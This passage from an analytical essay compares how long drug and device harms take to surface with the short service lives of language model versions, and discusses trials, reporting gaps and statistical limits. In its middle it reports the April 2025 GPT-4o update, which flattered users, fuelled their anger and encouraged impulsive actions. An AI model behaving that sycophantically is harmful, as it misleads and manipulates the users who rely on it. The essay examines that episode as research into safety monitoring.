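Harm that follows soon after exposure is easier to detect because the cases appear soon after launch and cluster in a short period when few would occur by chance. If the same 12 cases of intussusception had been spread over the year after vaccination, they would have been indistinguishable from the hundreds expected in that time.

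The number of users can't by itself explain how quickly a problem is found. The Johnson & Johnson vaccine reached 6.8 million people in about six weeks, while surgeons fitted only about 1,100 ASR hips a month. But Vioxx had far more users than either and stayed on sale for more than five years. Wide use speeds detection only if somebody can tell which cases the product caused. It also means that more people are harmed during a delay. In the trial that ended sales, Vioxx caused 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients. Moslemzadeh and colleagues multiply this rate by 80 million users to suggest that the drug may have caused 1.3 million extra events worldwide. That is probably much too high, because many people took the drug only briefly, but even a tenth of it would be 130,000 heart attacks or strokes.

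Good reporting can reveal a safety problem even when relatively few people use a product. Vioxx reached more than 800 times as many people as the ASR hip implant, but the Australian registry recorded almost every hip operation and its outcome. For heart devices, the FDA and manufacturers rely more on complaints. Healio (2024) reports on 137 class I recalls of these devices from 2013 to 2022, and gives a range of 6 to 54 complaints before a recall began. Between 953 and 28,446 units of each device had been distributed, so the complaints covered only a small fraction of them.

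A safety signal does not guarantee action. Onakpoya and colleagues found that drugs whose first reports of harm came quickly were not withdrawn any sooner after those reports. Companies and regulators still have to agree on the cause and decide whether patients would be better off without the product. The pause of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine in April 2021 was much easier to accept because Americans could get two others.

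### When the product keeps changing

The FDA lets manufacturers modify a high-risk device by adding a supplement to its original approval. Dubin and colleagues studied 373 devices, which had accumulated 10,776 supplements, a median of 2.5 per device per year. About two-thirds of the supplements concerned manufacturing, such as a new way of sterilising parts, and 15% changed the design or components. 1.2% were of the type that requires clinical data.

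Devices with more changes had more recalls. Each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall and a 32% higher risk of a class I recall. The changes may not have caused the recalls. When a device is widely used, its maker has more reasons to modify it and patients have more chances to discover its faults. Some changes are also made to fix faults.

In a few cases, the connection between a device change and a later recall is clearer. In 2010, the FDA approved a change to the sleeve that stops the HeartMate II heart pump's tube from bending too sharply. A class I recall followed two years later because sleeves of this kind were coming loose. The FDA's recall database does not connect the two events, so Dubin and colleagues had to find the link in other records.

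Frequent changes also make it misleading to measure from a device's original approval. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart, reached the market in 2004 through a supplement to the approval of a device from the mid-1990s. Medtronic recalled it in 2007 because the wires were failing, more than ten years after the original approval but only about three years after that model went on sale. The 1.9-year median for high-risk devices has the same problem because it is measured from the original approval even if a later modification caused the recall.

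Moderate-risk devices can form even longer chains. Their makers usually have to show only that a new device is similar to one already on the market, called its predicate. CEPR's *FDA fails to protect Americans from medical device industry* cites a study of devices in Class I recalls from 2017 to 2021. Of the 127 devices whose predicates the researchers could trace, 44.1% had been cleared based on a device that had also been in a Class I recall.

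To find a bad model within a family, investigators need to know which model each patient received. If a family had four hip models with 10,000 patients each, and the five-year revision rate was 4% for three of them and 11% for the fourth, the rate for the whole family would be 5.75%, which might pass for ordinary variation. Separate records for each model would show the fourth's higher rate. Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues want health systems to record each device's unique identifier so that investigators can trace problems to the right product.

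Splitting the records leaves each new model with few patients at first, but investigators can make up for this by using what they know about related models. After RotaShield, the makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each tested theirs on more than 60,000 infants, largely to check for intussusception. The trials found no increase in intussusception, so doctors could use the vaccines with much more confidence. Much larger studies after the vaccines' launch found a small risk, well below RotaShield's.

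Regulators are sometimes slow to extend a warning from one drug to similar ones. Lasser and colleagues found that in 1983 the heart drug timolol received a boxed warning about the danger of stopping it suddenly. Metoprolol and atenolol, which belong to the same family of drugs, got the same warning in 1985 and 1987. Three other drugs in the family still lacked it in the 2000 edition of the *Physicians' Desk Reference*.

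## How much can be learned about a version before it is replaced?

People can discover a fault within days if it shows up in many conversations. In April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it five days later. But a harm that takes a year to develop will usually appear after most people have stopped using the version that caused it, even if that version had many users. Published research also tends to come late. According to *When Technology Outruns Science*, among comparative evaluations published in 2026 whose newest model had an identifiable successor, 97% came out after the successor's release.

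### The spans side by side

On OpenRouter, a leading version carries a substantial share of traffic for roughly four months (its usage life). Developers have typically kept main versions available for about 500 days (their service life). The table compares both periods with the record for drugs and devices, measuring all times from launch. Early events, such as warnings, are compared with both periods because a warning is most useful while people are still using the product. Withdrawal makes a product unavailable, as retirement does, so the table compares it only with service life.

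| Event | Median time from launch | Multiple of a 4-month usage life | Multiple of a 500-day service life |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recall of a high-risk device | 1.9 years | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| First safety action on a quickly approved cancer drug | 2.2 years | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| First published report of harm from a product later withdrawn | 4 years | 12 | 2.9 |
| First safety event for a new US drug | 4.2 years | 12.6 | 3.1 |
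| Withdrawal of a US drug for safety reasons | Up to 2 years | | Up to 1.5 |
| First withdrawal of a product in any country | 10 years | | 7.3 |

The first published report of harm is the closest match for a safety signal, because the other early events are actions that companies or regulators took after a signal. The median time to that report was four years, or 12 usage lives of four months each. Four years would be 24 usage lives if a usage life were two months, and 6 if it were eight months. Google's stable models of 2026 have an estimated median service life of 142 days, so four years is about ten of their service lives.

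Among the 222 drugs that Downing and colleagues followed, only a quarter of the first safety events came within 2.5 years of approval. If the FDA had retired every new drug after 500 days, more than three-quarters of those events would have come too late. Of the four products described in the previous section, only the Johnson & Johnson vaccine produced a strong signal within four months. RotaShield and Vioxx took up to 500 days, and the ASR hip took longer.

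These ratios are a poor forecast of how long harms from language models will take to appear. The drug figures cover only products that were found to have problems. A new drug gains patients gradually, while a company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day. A developer can also withdraw a model because its answers look bad, without waiting for evidence that anyone was hurt. This suggests that problems with models should surface faster than problems with drugs.

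In some ways, model versions are harder to study than drugs. A patient's medical record usually lists the drug, but no hospital routinely records which model version a patient has been talking to. The patient may not know either, especially if an app changed its default model.

### How many uses are enough?

The limit described earlier for drug trials also applies to model versions. If a version answers $n$ requests and somebody checks every answer without finding a particular harm, the true rate of that harm is probably below $3/n$. Doctors call this the rule of three, and it works well for samples of more than about 30. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever somebody reports a complication rate of zero.

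By the same formula, if a harm occurs in a fraction $p$ of uses, it takes about $3/p$ uses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

| How rare the harm is | Uses needed | Time at 10,000 checked uses a day | Time at 1 million checked uses a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 days | 7 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 300 days | 3 days |
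| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 8 years | 30 days |

The table's figures apply to uses that somebody checks. If users report only one harmful answer in a hundred, a million uses a day yield no more reports than 10,000 checked uses. A harm that occurs once in a million uses would then take 300 days to produce a first report instead of three. A single report is rarely conclusive, and a 95% chance of at least five cases takes about $9.2/p$ uses, three times as many as a single case.

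Most formal trials are far too small to find rare harms. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* covers 73 randomised trials in medicine, with a median of 100 participants. If half the participants in a trial of that size used the AI and none of them came to harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 6%. The 73 trials had 24,150 participants in total, but they tested many different models, so their results can't be combined to show that any one version is safe.

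The rule of three is also not enough on its own when the harm has other causes. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a safety study that regulators required for an inhaled painkiller. The researchers planned to recruit 1,250 patients within two years. If none of them had developed liver problems, the rule would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 of the patients to have liver problems even without the drug, so they added comparison groups who did not get it.

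Drug regulators advise against dividing the number of complaints by the number of users to get a rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that official guidance tells companies not to estimate how common a side effect is from spontaneous reports. The guidance recommends the rule of three instead, even though it can make a rare side effect look more common than it is.

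Complaints can still help to show whether there are more cases than chance would produce, as they did for RotaShield. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends doing the calculation twice, once with the cases on record and once with up to ten times as many, to allow for missing reports. Imagine that a million people use a model version for 60 days, and that a certain illness strikes 10 people in every 100,000 each year. Chance alone would produce about

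$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{10}{100{,}000} \times \frac{60}{365} \approx 16$$

cases among them. If five users report the illness, that looks reassuring. If those five are a tenth of the true number, there were 50 cases, three times as many as expected. Without knowing how many cases go unreported, an investigator can't tell a safe version from a dangerous one.

### Four delays

The rule of three deals only with numbers. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a treatment had no side effects to ask also how thoroughly the researchers looked, and for how long. Time matters because detection has several stages, and more users speed up only one of them:

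$$T = T_{\text{harm}} + T_{\text{report}} + T_{\text{cases}} + T_{\text{investigation}}.$$

The first term is the time from using the product to suffering the harm. The second is the time until somebody reports it. The third is the time until enough reports accumulate, and the last is the time needed to establish the cause.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 people start using a new version every day. It harms one in 10,000 of them, or ten people a day. One case in 50 leads to a report that names the version, which makes one report every five days. Each report arrives a week after the harm. Investigators wait for five reports and then need two weeks to investigate.

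| | Immediate harm | Harm that takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Until the harm | 0 days | 365 days |
| Until the report | 7 days | 7 days |
| Until five reports have accumulated | 25 days | 25 days |
| Investigation | 14 days | 14 days |
| **Total** | **46 days** | **411 days** |
| If people use the version for 60 days | 14 days to spare | 351 days too late |
| If people use the version for 400 days | 354 days to spare | 11 days too late |

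Even the short-lived version leaves enough time to investigate the immediate harm, but the margin is small. The 25 days are an average, and the reports could by chance arrive more slowly. The investigation has about an 89% chance of finishing before day 60.

For the slow harm, the answer comes too late in both cases. All six million users of the 60-day version have stopped using it before the first of them falls ill, and about 600 will eventually be harmed. By the time investigators reach a conclusion about the 400-day version, 40 million people have used it, and about 4,000 of them have been or will be harmed. Most of those 4,000 are not yet ill, and withdrawing the version would not protect them, although a warning might persuade some to seek help early.

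The example assumes that brief use of the version can cause harm a year later. Some harms, such as gradual loss of a skill or growing emotional dependence, might instead take a year of regular use to develop. A version in service for only 60 days could not cause such a harm alone. Someone who always accepted an app's default might use six versions in that year, and investigators would have to work out whether one or all of them were responsible.

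A late finding is also harder to confirm. In the last stage, investigators would want to ask the same model the harmed person's questions and see how it answers, but outsiders usually can't do that once the developer has retired the version.

### Can millions of users make up for a short life?

The best argument against worrying about versions' short lives is that so many people use them. The drug Vioxx took more than five years to reach 80 million people. ChatGPT had 500 million active users when the GPT-4o update came out, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, so a harm to one user in a million would affect 500 people. On this view, a version can get more use in a week than most drugs get in a decade, so its lasting only a few months hardly matters.

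The argument is right for obvious and immediate faults, and the GPT-4o update is good evidence for it. The update made the model much more sycophantic, or overly agreeable. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives most of the dates.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
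| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update in ChatGPT |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | The problem is clear to OpenAI, which changes the model's standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins restoring the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | The rollback is complete for free users, with paying users to follow |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes a detailed explanation |

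OpenAI recognised the fault in GPT-4o three days after the release began. The Johnson & Johnson vaccine, the fastest of the medical cases, took 45 days to reach a pause. All four delays were short for GPT-4o. The fault was visible at once, people could complain within minutes, and the fault was common enough that OpenAI didn't have to wait for cases to build up. The investigation could be brief because OpenAI still had the previous version and could restore it without proof of injury.

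OpenAI quickly detected a change in the model's behaviour and acknowledged that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. But four days of user feedback could not show whether the change had made anyone ill.

The episode also shows why testing on more users doesn't always help. Before the release, OpenAI ran a small A/B test, in which different users get different versions, and the results were good because users liked the new model. A larger test would have measured more precisely how much users liked the model and its flattery, but it would not have shown that the flattery was a problem. OpenAI's other tests also looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway.

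User approval may even have caused part of the problem. OpenAI had begun training the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can collect a huge number of ratings that all favor the wrong behavior.

If a million people a day started using the version in the invented example, instead of 100,000, five reports would accumulate in two and a half days instead of 25. Identifying the immediate harm would then take about 24 days instead of 46, and identifying the slow harm would take 389 days instead of 411. The slow harm would be identified just before the 400-day version was replaced, but almost eleven months after the 60-day version was. Even with more users, identifying the slow harm would take at least 386 days.

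Total usage can hide how briefly each person has used a version. If six million people each use a version for 60 days, they accumulate almost a million user-years of exposure. But none of them has used it for more than 60 days, so their experience contains no information about what happens after a year of use.

Missing reports are the other weakness. In the earlier example with 100,000 new users a day, the 60-day version would harm 600 people. If only one case in 5,000 led to a report, because people didn't connect the harm with the model or were too embarrassed to mention it, there would be an 89% chance that nobody reported it. *Missing data as data* points out that if 99% of a city's residents confirm that they have not had a burglary, burglaries are probably rare there, but if 10% confirm it and the rest don't reply, we know much less. A developer that has received no complaints is usually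 in the second situation.

Developers could learn more by looking for harms themselves instead of waiting for complaints. They could check a random sample of conversations, or ask users months later how they are. Checking conversations would reveal harmful answers sooner, but it would be less useful for finding harms that happen outside the conversation. Developers would still have to give those harms time to develop before a follow-up survey could find them.

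### Two trials and the models they tested

Trials avoid the problem of missing reports because researchers measure what happens to every participant, but trials take time to run and publish. Two well-known trials from 2025 show how much of a model's time in service this can take.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is a study by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR asked 16 programmers to complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor. The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

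The second trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work of the kind needed to make a virus. The 153 participants had little experience and were given eight weeks in a laboratory. Half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off, while the others had only the internet. Of the people with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

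| | Becker and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | February to June 2025 | 26 June to 22 August 2025 |
| Publication | July 2025 | 18 February 2026 |
| Time from last data to publication | Weeks | 180 days |

The next table shows when the developers retired the models on their own APIs. The dates come from Anthropic and OpenAI, and from Releasebot for Gemini.

| Trial | Model | Retirement | Time since publication |
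|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28 October 2025 | 3 to 4 months |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 February 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hong and colleagues | GPT-4.5 preview | 14 July 2025 | 7 months before publication |
| | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 15 June 2026 | 117 days |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | 168 days |
| | o4-mini | 23 October 2026 | 247 days |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | 1 December 2026 | 286 days |
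| | o3 and GPT-5 | 11 December 2026 (scheduled) | 296 days |

A careful trial can be completed and published while most of the models it tests are still in service, as both teams showed. But by the time each team published, its models were no longer current. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 before Becker and colleagues published. When Hong and colleagues published, all three companies had newer main models, and Opus 4.1 had been gone from the Claude app for a month.

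The models also changed during the biology trial. Participants got GPT-5 on 7 August and Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. OpenAI removed the GPT-4.5 preview from its API in the trial's third week, though participants may still have been able to use it in ChatGPT. The trial therefore measured the effect of access to whatever the three companies offered that summer. That was sensible for a study of what a beginner could do in practice, but the results can't show whether any one version was safe.

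Its main result also offers limited reassurance, because so few people in either group completed the core tasks that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

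A larger trial could give a clearer answer, but it would take longer. By a standard calculation, it would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. If the same laboratory ran four batches of participants one after another, data collection alone would take 32 weeks, and most users would probably have moved to newer models before it ended.

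The age of the models matters more for some questions than for others. Becker and colleagues say that later models might speed up the same programmers at the same work, so the 19% slowdown they measured applies to models from early 2025. Their finding that people misjudged how much AI was helping them is partly about the people, so it may well hold for later models.

### Measured lags in medical research

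The best measurements of this problem come from medicine, where several teams have compared publication dates with model dates across thousands of papers. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, searched biomedical abstracts for the names of models that researchers had used and found 8,931 uses in 5,242 papers. In 42% of cases, the developer had retired the model by the time of publication or would do so within two years. Where the model had a retirement date, that date was a median of 538 days after publication.

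That median owes a lot to GPT-4, which OpenAI kept available for unusually long. Papers on Claude and Gemini models had much less time.

| Model | Papers | Average time from publication to retirement | Papers published after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2,466 | 660 days | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 170 | 345 days | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 172 | 98 days | 57 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61 | 81 days | 13 |
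| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 101 | 58 days | 43 |

The 42% figure is out of date. Wolfrath and colleagues collected their retirement dates in July 2026, when GPT-4o, which accounted for 1,302 papers, did not have one. OpenAI has since announced that the last main GPT-4o snapshots will close in January 2027. If all 1,302 papers came out less than two years before that closure, the share would rise to 56%. Some are older, so the true share is between 42% and 56%.

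Faster peer review would solve only part of the problem. In the journal articles with usable dates in *When Technology Outruns Science*, the newest model tested was a median of 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript. Publication took another 137 days. Of the articles published after a successor's release, 81% were submitted after that release too. Preprints, which are posted without waiting for peer review, covered models with a median age of 218 days.

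*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) attributes the age of models at submission more to researchers' choice of models than to the length of their studies. Across 11,628 papers, the average time from a model's release to a study's publication grew from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen in mid-2026. Randomised trials, usually the strongest evidence, had a median of 21 months. But 62% of those trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind the model's release than other work.

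This last result is weaker than it sounds, partly because it rests on 22 trials. The researchers also ran a separate check that assumed a paper naming a family such as GPT-4 used the oldest release, so their main method seems to assume it used the newest one available. Under that assumption, a trial that began with an early GPT-4 and took two years would look almost up to date. Only half of the randomised trials gave enough detail to identify the version, so the length of trials may matter more than Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude. They suggest that researchers choose the newest model when they register a trial, or design the trial so that they can replace the model partway through, which is sound advice either way.

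Strong evidence on safety is even scarcer. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that only 0.7% of the papers that dealt with safety guardrails used a randomised, controlled or prospective design.

Reviews that combine many studies take even longer. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports an average of 67.3 weeks, or 471 days, between registering a systematic review and publishing it. The typical evaluation covers a model that is 474 days old. If a review were registered on the day that evaluation appeared, the model would be about 945 days old when the review came out, and no main version of Claude or Gemini has stayed in service that long.

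Researchers outside medicine have the same problem. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) ends with a check of the 15 models it names, ten of which could no longer be queried. All ten were withdrawn in June or July 2026. Some have published weights, so a determined reader could run them elsewhere.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) reports that the typical paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one available at the time, on Epoch AI's index. Most papers don't say when the tests took place, so the researchers had to estimate the dates. For the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the gap was only 3.52 points. This difference suggests that the 10.45-point figure is too high, although careful authors may be more likely both to give dates and to use better models.

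### Do findings carry over to the next version?

Findings about an old version would matter more if the next one behaved much like it. There are good reasons to expect some similarity, since developers often reuse training methods and data, and some numbered releases barely change a model's benchmark scores. In *Authors' Reply*, Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026) agree that studies of "GPT-4" may cover several models that behave differently, but point out that the treatments combined in a medical review are rarely identical either.

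GPT-4o gives evidence both that findings about one version can apply to the next and that an update can make them out of date. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in the model for some time before April 2025, so the tendency seems to have lasted through several updates. Then one more update made it much worse. OpenAI had tested the individual changes separately and each had looked beneficial, but together they produced a model that the company had to withdraw. By then, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, all under the same name.

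Newer versions aren't reliably better at a given task. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* found that more recent models scored higher on average, but that models of the same age differed widely. It advises hospitals to stay on a fixed version and test again before upgrading. Gringras and Salahshoor cite work by METR in which changing a model's tools and instructions made more difference on some tasks than changing the version.

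Evidence that one version is harmful is more useful for judging the next version than evidence that it is safe. If one version encourages dangerous decisions, testers should look for the same fault in the next, and the test takes little effort to run once somebody has written it. After April 2025, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. Now suppose five successive versions each handle a million checked conversations without a certain harm. If they all behave alike, the rule of three puts the rate of that harm below 0.6 per million. But if the fifth has a new fault, the four million conversations with its predecessors contain no information about it, and the upper limit for that version is 3 per million.
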